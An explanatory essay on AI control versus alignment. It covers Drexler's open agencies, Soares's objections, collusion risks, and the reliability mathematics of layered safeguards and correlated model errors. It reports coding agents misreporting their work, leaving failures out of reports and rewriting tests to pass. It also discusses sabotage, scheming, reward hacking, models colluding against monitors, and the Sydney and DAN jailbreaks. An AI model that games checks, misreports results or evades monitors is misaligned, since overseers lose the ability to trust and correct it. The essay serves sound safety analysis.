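# Can containing a misaligned AI replace aligning it?

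## What is the difference between containing a misaligned model and aligning it?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. Developers steer the training towards the behaviour they want, but they cannot prove that they got it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from an international meeting in May, judges that current techniques for putting numerical bounds on a model's behaviour cannot give strong assurance about the most advanced systems. Developers can keep improving the model until it deserves trust, or they can design the system around it so that its remaining flaws do little harm.

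A model is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers and users intend, even when nobody checks. "Alignment" can mean this property or the work of producing it. Residual misalignment means the unintended aims or habits that training could not remove. Eric Drexler used the phrase in arguing that the structure around AI systems can limit their effects.

Containment is everything outside the model that limits the harm it can do, including divided roles, small reversible steps, restricted access and review. Researchers often call it "AI control" when it assumes a hostile model. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Jan Leike describes the basic idea as building systems around capable models so that the models cannot cause harm even if they are misaligned. Much of containment consists of limiting affordances, the things a system is able to do in its setting, such as running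 code, spending money or reaching the internet. A model may have the skill to delete a customer database, but without the password it lacks the affordance.

### An agent that hides some of its failures

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its software. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. This one fixes bugs, updates components, runs tests and writes a short report after each job. It is competent and mostly does what the company asks, but it has a slight tendency to hide its failures by leaving them out of the report.

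Ryan Greenblatt describes a real case much like this one in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the problem only when trying to use the machines. The post draws mostly on experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and Greenblatt thought it quite likely that this particular behaviour would decrease a lot within a year.

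Studies from later in 2026 still readily found AI agents misreporting their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real development sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, although the instructions had asked the agent to report how it had scoped the work.

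Agents behave better on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents in small repositories that each offered a right thing to do and a shortcut that made the work look finished. Most of the fourteen configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. This fits Greenblatt's impression that problems are concentrated in large tasks and in tasks that a program can't easily check, so "slight tendency" probably describes some agents on some work accurately and understates the problem for others.

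Alignment work on the company's agent tries to remove the tendency itself. Greenblatt suspects that it comes mainly from training that rewards work on hard-to-check tasks for merely looking complete. If that is right, the remedy is better grading. Developers would catch omissions during training and reward reports that admit failure, across enough kinds of task that the agent also admits failure on jobs nobody grades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan along these lines. Developers first improve their ability to judge a model's work, then use those judgements to improve the model, then find out which further situations the training has to cover. If the work succeeds, the agent reports the failed script even when nobody is watching, whatever passwords it holds.

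Containment leaves the model's tendency in place and limits the harm it can cause. The agent can propose changes, but only the company can release them. The company gives the agent a password for the test database and withholds the one for the real database. A second model compares every report with the log of commands. New versions go to a few customers first, and the company keeps the old version ready to restore. The next time a script fails and the agent leaves it out of its report, the company loses only an afternoon of work. Shah and colleagues base this approach on how computer security treats an untrusted insider, an employee with legitimate access whom the organisation still monitors.

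Suppose the agent does 1,000 jobs a year, fails at 100 of them and hides ten of those failures. Training that halves its tendency to hide failures would leave five hidden a year. Containment would not reduce the ten, but a checker may catch most of them. The detector that Yang and colleagues built flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of everyday reports, and about one alarm in eleven was false. At that rate, one or two of the company's ten would get through, and the staged release would limit the damage from those. But the 87% comes from ordinary work, and an agent that tried to fool the checker might get many more past it.

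Containment and alignment work can also interfere with each other. A checker's verdicts are easy to collect in large numbers, so a company may want to use them to train the model. Shah and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to conceal the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The checker would then no longer be reliable, and the model might be worse than before.

### Sabotage, cheating and poor work

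A misleading report can have quite different causes. Suppose one of the company's tests starts failing and the agent reports a fix. The test now passes, but the software is still broken.

One possibility is that the agent deliberately left a flaw in the code that will later serve its own aims, and worded its report so that nobody looks there. An agent that sabotages code in this way would normally also be scheming, which means hiding misaligned aims in order to pursue them later.

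Another is reward hacking, or cheating to score well. Here the agent has no further plan. It rewrote the test to make it pass because passing tests earned reward in training, often regardless of whether the underlying software worked.

The agent may instead have misread the cause, written a repair that does not work and reported it in good faith. One case in Yang and colleagues' collection looks like this. An agent added code to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist. But the routine it called discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the user learned that the repair had failed only after restarting the server and getting the same errors. People in the field use "slop" for work that looks sound but is not, when the agent had no plan to deceive.

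Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment if the AI system knowingly goes against its developer's intent, and as a mistake if the system did not know what its output would lead to. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias that training has left in the model. By that definition, sabotage, cheating and the company agent's habit of leaving out failures are all misalignment, while the database repair was probably a mistake.

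Real cases are not always easy to classify. Greenblatt once asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. In its report, it described the leftover code as a measure for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said that it had not. The agent may have been cheating, or it may have done the work badly and described it too favourably. Greenblatt guesses that such behaviour comes from a mix of habits that did well in training, with no coherent hidden goal behind it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of intent by measuring only whether the agent did the work it reported.

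The cause matters to the company because it determines which safeguards might work. A saboteur will look for gaps between them. A model that cheats will try to get past whichever check determines its reward, and tends to leave the others alone. A model that does poor work isn't trying to get past any safeguard, but a person or another system has to be able to recognise that the work is poor. Greenblatt thinks poor work is the problem most likely to dominate around the time AI systems completely take over AI research, but that scheming would become a much bigger worry if models came to do more of their reasoning in forms people cannot read.

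### From Bostrom's division to the agents of 2026

The distinction between containing an AI and aligning it is older than today's language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the ways people could stay safe from a machine far more intelligent than themselves into two groups. As John Danaher summarizes them in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), capability control limits what the machine can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are, while motivation selection tries to give it safe motives.

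The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarize Bostrom's list of capability controls, which includes boxing (cutting the machine off from the world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information), tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some boundary, and incentives to cooperate. The notes also point out that boxing is difficult because a machine has to interact with the world to be useful. Current containment methods descend from this list, but hardly anyone stunts a coding agent. Companies want the model's full ability, so they try to limit the tools and access it has.

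Bostrom did not present the two groups of methods as rivals. According to *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading group, he ends the chapter by asking which set of methods is best in a given situation.

Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical machine, but the situation he described now exists. In late 2026, companies leave agents to work alone for long stretches and come back to a report. Yang and colleagues point out that developers often accept the work after reading only that report, and that an agent that picks up the job later may have no other record to build on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that AI developers now use their own models throughout the organisation, including to automate safety evaluation and oversight, and that this makes it harder for them to tell whether their oversight works. Also in 2026, agents that were supposed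 to run in isolation broke into another company's systems.

### Three claims about replacing alignment

The claim that containment can replace alignment may mean any of three things, and people often use evidence for the weakest version to support the strongest.

The boldest claim is that containment can permanently replace alignment, so developers could stop trying to build trustworthy models and work on the safeguards around them instead. For this to be true, the safeguards would have to keep working as models become more capable than the people and older models that check them, and the contained models would have to remain useful enough that nobody is tempted to let them out. Success with the agents of 2026 is weak evidence that these conditions will hold. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability widens, and Leike thinks it is unclear how well control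 techniques will carry over to superhuman models. The *Superintelligence 13* notes also warn that a less careful developer may build an uncontained system that outcompetes the contained one.

A more modest claim is that containment can replace alignment for a time. Developers would use contained models they do not yet trust, mainly for alignment research, and use the results to build models they can trust. The evidence for this plan depends on whether the contained models produce good research and whether developers can measure how close a model comes to getting past its safeguards. Developers usually measure this by having a "red team" train or instruct a model to try. Leike doubts that anyone can do this reliably yet, because it is hard to know whether the red team has thought of every strategy or drawn out everything the model can do. A reader replying to Leike suggested giving the model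 extra advantages in the test, such as full knowledge of the defences and a secret place to write notes. If the safeguards still hold, there is some margin for what the red team missed.

The weakest claim is that containment can back up alignment. Shah and colleagues build their whole approach on this, with a well-trained model as the first line of defence and limits on the system as the second. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general case for such layers, arguing that potentially catastrophic harm requires an extremely high level of safety and that it is doubtful any single technique can reach it. Leike rejects containment as a replacement for alignment but accepts it as a backup, since a monitor takes few resources and has almost no downside.

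Containment has to meet a much lower standard as a back-up to alignment than as a replacement for it. The company's checker is a useful back-up if it catches failures that training missed, even if it also misses some. To replace alignment, it would have to catch every failure that could ruin the company. The strongest evidence against relying on the checker as a back-up would be that it misses the same failures as training, for instance because the checking model came out of the same training as the agent and overlooks the same things.

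## Why might the structure around models matter more than perfecting any one of them?

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, made one of the most developed cases for relying on structure. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he argues that discussions of AI risk have usually assumed a single powerful "unitary agent" that has its own goals, makes plans people may be unable to read, and carries them out itself, against opposition if necessary. Such an agent may deceive the people who try to control it, and they may have only one chance to set its goals.

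An open agency divides the same work among many systems. Several models each propose a plan, other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out small pieces of it within a budget and a schedule. Further models check the results and report to people, who can revise the plan. The goal is part of the planning models' instructions, so people can change it by rewriting them. Drexler thinks the arrangement fits large jobs that need many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. For driving a car or playing a board game, a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic.

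### A factory with a flawed plan

Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory in three years for $200 million. It gives five planning models the goal, the budget and a survey of the site. One of them learned in training to make plans look cheap, because its graders preferred cheap ones. The survey shows soft clay at the northern end, but this model's plan assumes firm ground everywhere, which saves $15 million on foundations.

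A unitary agent with the same habit would also sign the contracts and write the progress reports. Its assumption about the ground might never appear anywhere a person would look, so the company might not discover the clay until the factory floor cracked.

In an open agency, the model has to write out its plan because other systems will carry it out. People and critics can then inspect the plan, and Drexler suggests that they reject plans that are poorly explained. Planning and judging are also separate roles, so the model that makes plans look cheap does not judge them. A critic that compares the foundation drawings with the survey may well notice that the survey shows clay. If it doesn't, someone may still ask why one plan lacks the deep foundations that the other four include.

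Suppose everyone misses the problem and the managers choose the cheap plan. The first contract covers only test piles, which are columns driven into the ground to see how much weight it will bear. The agent in charge has limited affordances. It can spend $2 million but has no access to the rest of the budget, so it can't make a very expensive mistake. The piles sink further than the plan predicted, a monitoring model reports the difference, and the managers go back to the other plans. Because the company worked in small steps, it lost only $2 million and perhaps two months, without anyone having to find or fix the flaw in the planning model.

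This works because test piles reveal soft ground early and cheaply. If the plan had included control software with a flaw that appears only at full output, every small step would have gone well and the loss would have come at the end. The critics and monitors also need information that does not come from the planner. If the planning model had summarised the survey for them, they would have had no reason to look for clay.

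A reader who commented on Drexler's post pointed out that a company can put time limits and budgets on a single agent too. This part of the case therefore supports containment in general more than open agencies in particular. The same reader argued that a written plan may still be deceptive, so engineers would also need to examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan.

Another commenter pointed out that people convey little information by choosing among plans. Picking one of eight supplies three bits, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. Picking one of four billion would supply only 32 bits, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bytes, at eight bits each, so the planning model settles nearly all the details. The commenter suggested having people compare drafts two at a time, with each new pair building on the last answer. Four billion drafts compared this way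 would yield two billion bits of guidance. Nobody will read that many drafts, but the comment suggests that managers should send plans back with objections several times instead of voting once on a finished set.

### Narrow roles and short tasks

In *Role Architectures*, a companion article, Drexler explains why a model in one of these roles may need less alignment than a public chatbot. A chatbot has to behave well whatever its users type, and early ones sometimes failed badly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into a misbehaving persona called Sydney, and ChatGPT users got around its restrictions with a prompt called DAN. The critic in the factory project receives only plans and surveys, and can only send back comments. Its developers only have to make it behave acceptably in that one job, which is much easier than making it behave well everywhere.

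Drexler also wants tasks to be short and separate. A model starts each one in the same state and carries no memory to the next, so it behaves more predictably and has little opportunity to pursue a scheme across many tasks. It can still plan far ahead, since it can write a three-year plan within a single task. Some jobs do need memory, as when an engineering model adds to a shared library of designs. For those, Drexler recommends storing information in a form that others can read, so they can audit where it came from and how the models use it. He expects this to be difficult, because readable memory may make the system less capable.

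Adding a role to an open agency takes only another set of instructions and some computing time, whereas a firm that wants a second auditor has to find, train and pay one. Drexler argues that if one capable model could do the whole job alone, it can also fill all the separate roles, so a company might as well divide the job and get the extra transparency and safety.

If this is right, each model can be held to a much lower standard. A model only has to do roughly what people want most of the time, because the structure contains the occasional serious mistake. Developers could also use their most capable models for safety work before they trust those models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of these ideas, Drexler argues that people therefore don't have to choose between limiting what AI can do and relying on alignment.

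The structure around the models fails if they collude against the people they work for. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) treats the models as potential deceivers. Collusion is easier when there are few participants, when they have similar histories and objectives, when they can communicate freely, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others did. Designers can make it harder by using many different critics, any one of which might expose a deception, by restricting which models can message each other, and by giving each model only the information its task requires. Several of these measures also improve the work, since a critic that never talks to the planner is more likely to judge the plan independently. Making the models different enough is probably the hardest part, since five copies of one model share a training history whatever their instructions.

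### What if nobody can guarantee an aligned model?

Drexler argues that safe use of AI does not require perfectly aligned models. Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) that developers could not count on getting such models anyway. Großmann claims that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe.

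Alignment is hard to define because people's values differ, conflict and change over time. AI systems may also change those values. If people who work with agents every day come to accept more independent agents, the standard for judging those agents has changed. Judging by results doesn't solve the problem either. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, this would have been aligned behaviour. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the same act would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on results.

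These are serious problems for anyone trying to align AI with human values in general. They matter less for a model that only has to try to do what its developers and users intend. A company doesn't need a theory of value to want its software agent to report failed jobs honestly. Großmann notes that intentions can also be unclear, because they may mean the literal instruction, the goal behind it, or whatever result the user would have approved of. But Großmann accepts that developers can specify targets for narrow tasks, and Drexler wants to give models narrow tasks.

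The case against guaranteeing a model's behaviour is stronger. Developers train a model on a finite set of examples, using imperfect measures of what they want, and then release it into situations that the examples did not cover. Good behaviour in training is limited evidence of how the model will behave in those situations, and mathematical results rule out a general procedure for certifying models in every situation. Großmann adds that even a very low failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times.

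The same arithmetic applies to containment. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000 and its users give it ten million tasks a day. It then fails 1,000 times a day, and safeguards that stop 99% of those failures still let ten through. If the model misbehaves on each task with probability *p*, the safeguards miss each failure with probability *q*, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one uncontained failure in *N* tasks is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*. In this example, *pq* is one in a million, so the chance is about 63% after a million tasks and above 99.99% after ten million, or one day's use.

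Großmann does not present monitoring as a solution. The same paper cites evidence that monitors become less reliable when agents know someone is watching, and that the monitoring systems companies use have gaps in coverage.

But containment can also reduce the damage from each failure. If an uncontained failure causes an average loss of *L*, the expected loss is *N* × *p* × *q* × *L*. Alignment work reduces *p*, better monitoring reduces *q*, and spending caps, restricted access and small steps reduce *L*, even for failures that nobody notices. A company can tolerate ten failures a day if each wastes an afternoon of work. That reasoning no longer applies when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the limit on damage then has to hold every time.

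Großmann argues that aligning individual AI systems is not enough when many of them interact. For example, public bodies that take comments, applications and legal filings have always relied on the fact that submitting hundreds of documents takes time and money. If AI assistants make this almost free, they can overwhelm an office even when each assistant does just what its user wanted. Großmann concludes that alignment does not carry over from single systems to groups, or from groups to a society that contains them, and that people have to establish it again at each level.

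This supports Drexler's view that concentrating on the behaviour of single models is a mistake. It is also a warning about open agencies, which are groups of models. A commenter on Drexler's post made the same point, citing corporations that do harm even though good people work in them. A company that has tested its planner, critics and monitors separately still has to test them together.

Another reason alignment would not be enough, according to Drexler, is that careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous even if developers knew how to guarantee a model's good behaviour. But those people could ignore advice about containment just as easily, so his point is a reason to build defences against other people's AI systems, whichever approach a developer takes. Großmann does not want developers to give up on alignment either, and describes it as an important form of risk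 control that should complement political and institutional measures.

### The comparison with constitutions and firms

People already depend on structures whose members are unreliable. The essay *Beyond Alignment* cites James Madison, who wrote in defence of the US Constitution that people would need no government if they were angels. The founders set up institutions that check one another rather than trying to make citizens or officials perfectly good. The essay adds that courts and elections let a society correct its mistakes. It proposes treating AI the same way, by accepting that systems will sometimes misbehave and making sure people can notice, correct and survive these failures.

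The Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox* points out that a bank teller may follow every rule and still unknowingly help a fraudster, so the bank also has transaction limits, audits and alarms for unusual patterns. It also notes that airlines have backup systems because pilots make mistakes, and that stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices plunge. The essay recommends controlling AI systems' access to computing power, networks and data, arguing that an AI system can affect the world only through the connections people give it. Those connections include the people who read what it writes, who are harder to restrict than a network.

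Firms come closest to what Drexler has in mind. A large engineering project already has planning teams, managers who choose between plans, departments with fixed budgets, and auditors. Drexler observes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that nobody in such a project understands all of it, yet people have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way.

The analogy is weaker in two respects, because AI workers, unlike people, can be copied and have no careers to lose. A bank may require two signatures on a large payment because two clerks rarely make the same mistake or accept the same bribe. *AI & Humans* (2026) points out that an organisation can bring in as many AI workers as it needs and put them to work at once. If those workers are copies of one model, a forged invoice that fools the first will probably fool the second, so the extra signature adds little.

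Copying has advantages too. A bank could try a model on 10,000 forged invoices before giving it the job, and then use exactly the model it had tested. It can't do that with a clerk. Drexler goes further and argues that in every role AI can be more stable, transparent and steerable than people, who have ambitions of their own. That may become true, but it isn't yet true of the coding agents of 2026 that misreport their own work.

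AI models may also come to differ from people in ability more than people differ from each other. An auditor is usually about as intelligent as the treasurer whose accounts they check, and some frauds still go on for years because the treasurer knows the business better. Courts and auditors have no experience of supervising someone far more capable than all of them at everything that matters. The success of human institutions is therefore good evidence that structure can handle unreliable members of roughly equal ability, but much weaker evidence that it can handle members far more capable than those checking them.

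Institutions can also resist changes to their goals. Drexler expects open agencies to be easy to redirect because their goals come from instructions. A commenter replied that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts and are notoriously hard to change, so designers would have to show that a particular open agency was different.

### Are the separate parts either too weak or too dangerous?

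Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superhuman AI, had already objected in July 2022 to an earlier version of Drexler's plan. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, each performing particular tasks, including developing new services. Soares argued that splitting AI up this way leads to one of two results. Either the separate services lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and they will not matter much, or one of them is a powerful general intelligence, and developers have to align it with all the usual difficulties. Soares wrote the objection as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and acknowledged that it might misrepresent the real one.

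Drexler's 2023 post contains an answer to the first possibility. It notes that dividing the labour does not require less capable models, since a model of any ability can fill any role. The factory company could use the best model in the world as planner, critic and monitor, in separate sessions with separate instructions, so an open agency does not have to be weak. But this answer also puts very capable models in the separate roles, which Soares considers dangerous.

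Drexler and Soares disagree about how much a role limits such a model. Drexler would say that the planner has a bounded task, no access to money or machinery, and critics as capable as it is. Soares expects that AI systems will at some point quickly become much more capable across many fields, and that the good behaviour their developers trained into them will not survive the change. Suppose that happened to the planner. It could not sign a contract, but other agents would still carry out its plan, and it would have worked out most of the details itself. If it understood the factory better than any manager or critic did, it could affect the world through the plan alone.

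Whether critics of equal ability would prevent this depends on how independent they are and whether a critic can find the flaw. Soares seems right that dividing up the work does not eliminate the alignment problem, but Drexler also seems right that it can make the problem smaller, since a flawed planner facing independent critics can do less than a flawed agent that controls everything. Drexler claimed little more than this in 2019, when he wrote in a section heading of *Reframing Superintelligence* that the safety features of AI services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling a general AI.

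Soares also expects undivided AI systems to improve so quickly that they end the world before people using divided ones can prevent it. No arrangement inside one company solves this problem. Drexler acknowledges that safety depends on what everyone builds and may require a level of human cooperation that is hard to achieve.

### Models that now work as agents

In 2023, Drexler started from the premise that large language models are not goal-seeking agents. They had learned to predict text, and they produced varied outputs on request, most of which people threw away. A planner like this has no interest in what happens to its plan, so it has no reason to defend it. But his *Role Architectures* warns that people can easily get a language model to play a deceptive or power-seeking character, that long-term memory would remove some of the safety, and that training on human feedback might give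 a model strong preferences of its own.

By 2026 these exceptions had become common. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, observes that AI development and use increasingly rely on systems that can act on the world and with other agents. The writer Taylor Pearson describes the software that companies now put around a model, such as Claude Code and Codex. This software lets the model leave notes for its future self and work through many steps while the user does something else. Drexler meant his short, separate tasks to avoid both. The 2023 post calls agents built on language models opaque and unitary, and perhaps not the best starting point for safe AI.

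Drexler has since changed the argument. His November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (later *The Resource Frame*) rests on the difference between evolution, which favored animals that tried to survive, and AI development, in which developers select models for how well they do tasks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways, but treats this as behavior they learn for a task. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a similar position in *What Does AI Want?*, noting that a language model does nothing when nobody is using it.

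Soares disputes this in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He accepts that language models do not seem to have preferences that are coherent over time, unless someone connects them to a prompt or software designed to produce such preferences. But a company that wants an agent to keep at a task for days has a reason to do that.

The agents that hide their failures are no longer neutral text predictors, but if Greenblatt is right that they act from a mix of habits, they have no persistent aim either.

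Much of the case for structure still holds after the change. The factory example didn't depend on the planner having no aims, and a spending cap works equally well on an agent that has them. *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, explains that Drexler thought AI could transform the world without agents, but never thought agents were impossible. The change does remove some safety that Drexler could once take for granted. An agent with memory can remember which critics caught it last time, and one that pursues a goal for days may resist a change of plan. Designers now have to restore these protections deliberately, for instance by clearing an agent's memory between tasks, which makes the agent somewhat less useful.

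Some developers have adopted separate roles for other reasons, such as getting more done. The newsletter *Creators' AI* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, tried to keep many agents working on one large project. At first the agents favoured small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the whole. Cursor then made some of them planners, which created tasks, and others workers, which carried out the tasks without coordinating with each other. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This worked much better, so dividing up roles need not make AI less useful. But Cursor's workers pushed their changes as soon as they finished. In an open agency, people would choose between the planners' proposals and limit how much a worker could change before someone reviewed it, and both would probably slow the project down.

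## When do several imperfect safeguards add up to a safe system?

In Drexler's factory, the company loses a lot of money on the bad plan only if the critics, the managers and the test piles all fail to detect the clay. Engineers call this fault tolerance, a system's ability to work safely even when some of its parts fail. How much protection it gives depends on how often the parts fail together.

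Suppose the software company has three safeguards against failures that its agent hides. One model compares the agent's report with the log of commands, another reads the changed code, and an automatic test runs the program. Each misses 10% of the hidden failures. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the second catches 90% of what the first misses and the third catches 90% of what remains, so all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the hidden failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai give the example of ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

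Suppose all three safeguards check the work against the same written description of what the software should do, and the description leaves something out. The two models have no basis for flagging the omission, and nobody wrote a test for the missing case. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. If each safeguard fails with probability *p*, and one shared cause accounts for a share *b* of each safeguard's failures, all three fail together with a probability of about *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^3. The first term is the probability that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the probability that the remaining failures coincide by chance. With *p* and *b* both at 10%, the total is 1% plus 0.07%, or about 1.07%, which is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent safeguards.

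The table gives the chance that every safeguard misses a hidden failure when each one alone misses 10%.

| Number of safeguards | No shared cause | 10% of misses shared | 30% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 3.00% |

Adding safeguards cannot bring the chance below *bp*. With 10% of misses shared, a fourth safeguard would lower the chance only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving the shared part would lower it to 0.59%. The company would gain much more from a better description of the software than from another reviewer who reads the old one.

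These figures assume that any one safeguard can block the work. If each safeguard also wrongly flags 10% of good work, three independent safeguards will together block 27% of it. A company that can't accept so many false alarms may block work only when at least two of the three flag it. False alarms then fall to 2.8%, but the share of hidden failures that get through rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, even if the safeguards' errors are independent.

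### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) worked out when such voting helps. He asked how a computer could give dependable answers if every component sometimes errs. His basic method was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the majority answer. The component that counts the votes can err too. If it errs with probability *ε*, and each machine errs with probability *η*, the chance of a wrong result is at most *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

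Repeating this procedure controls errors only if *ε* is below one in six. Even then, the system's error rate settles slightly above *ε*, so components that err 8% of the time give a system that errs roughly 10% of the time. A stricter version of the argument covers any machine but requires components that err less than 0.73% of the time. Its construction also roughly triples the number of components for each step added to the longest chain of operations, and von Neumann called it impractical. He then proposed sending each signal over a large bundle of lines. This can make failure arbitrarily rare, but only if errors on the lines stay statistically independent, so he added a stage that shuffles the lines.

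The limit set by the vote counter also applies to the software company. If a tired manager approves 5% of bad work regardless of what the checkers report, adding more checkers cannot bring the failure rate below 5%.

A faulty component in these lectures gives a wrong signal, but it does not send conflicting signals to different recipients. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), the computer scientists Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that a system needs 3*f* + 1 components in total to tolerate *f* that do. Tolerating one such component therefore takes four processors, although engineers had generally assumed that three were enough.

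*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, treats the components as generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. When the lieutenants tell each other their orders, the one told to attack hears that the order was to retreat, and cannot tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. Adding a fourth general lets the loyal lieutenants follow the majority of what they hear. Signatures that nobody can forge also help, because they prevent a lieutenant from misreporting the order, and Pease and colleagues found that 2*f* + 1 components are enough with such signatures. The software company could get some of the same benefit by having its checkers read a signed log of the agent's commands instead of another model's account of them.

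The bound holds even if the traitors coordinate, but the designer has to know that there are no more than *f* of them. A system of ten models could tolerate three traitors. But if all ten are copies of one model that has learned to sabotage a certain kind of task, all ten may be traitors.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers also tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program without talking to each other, then using a majority vote among the programs to hide each team's mistakes. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps and switched the system off if they disagreed. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

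In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced only about 127 cases in which more than one program failed.

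Some of the shared mistakes came from the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may have made the problem worse, since it removes unusual mistakes and leaves those that many people make. AI developers also test their models heavily, so the flaws that survive may be those that several developers' tests all miss.

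The experiment covered a single small program, and its conclusion was that voting may help less than the theory predicts, though it could still help. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with AI agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

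Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. When two programs in a group shared a fault, the third could not outvote them. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than a typical single program.

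### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, but these answers are not independent second opinions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models making rough numerical estimates. On any given question, the random variation between one model's answers was close to independent. But across questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together, because the model tended to miss in the same direction each time it was asked the same question. By a standard formula, *n* answers whose errors correlate at *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Thirty answers from one model therefore counted as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different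 models, with a correlation of 0.59, counted as 1.65.

Larger models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, it may therefore become harder to find two that make different mistakes. Models acting as judges also tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

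*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to testing a panel of checkers. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. It scored 72.0%, barely more than the 71.8% of its best member, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94%. The difficulty of the items, some of which people also disagree about, explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

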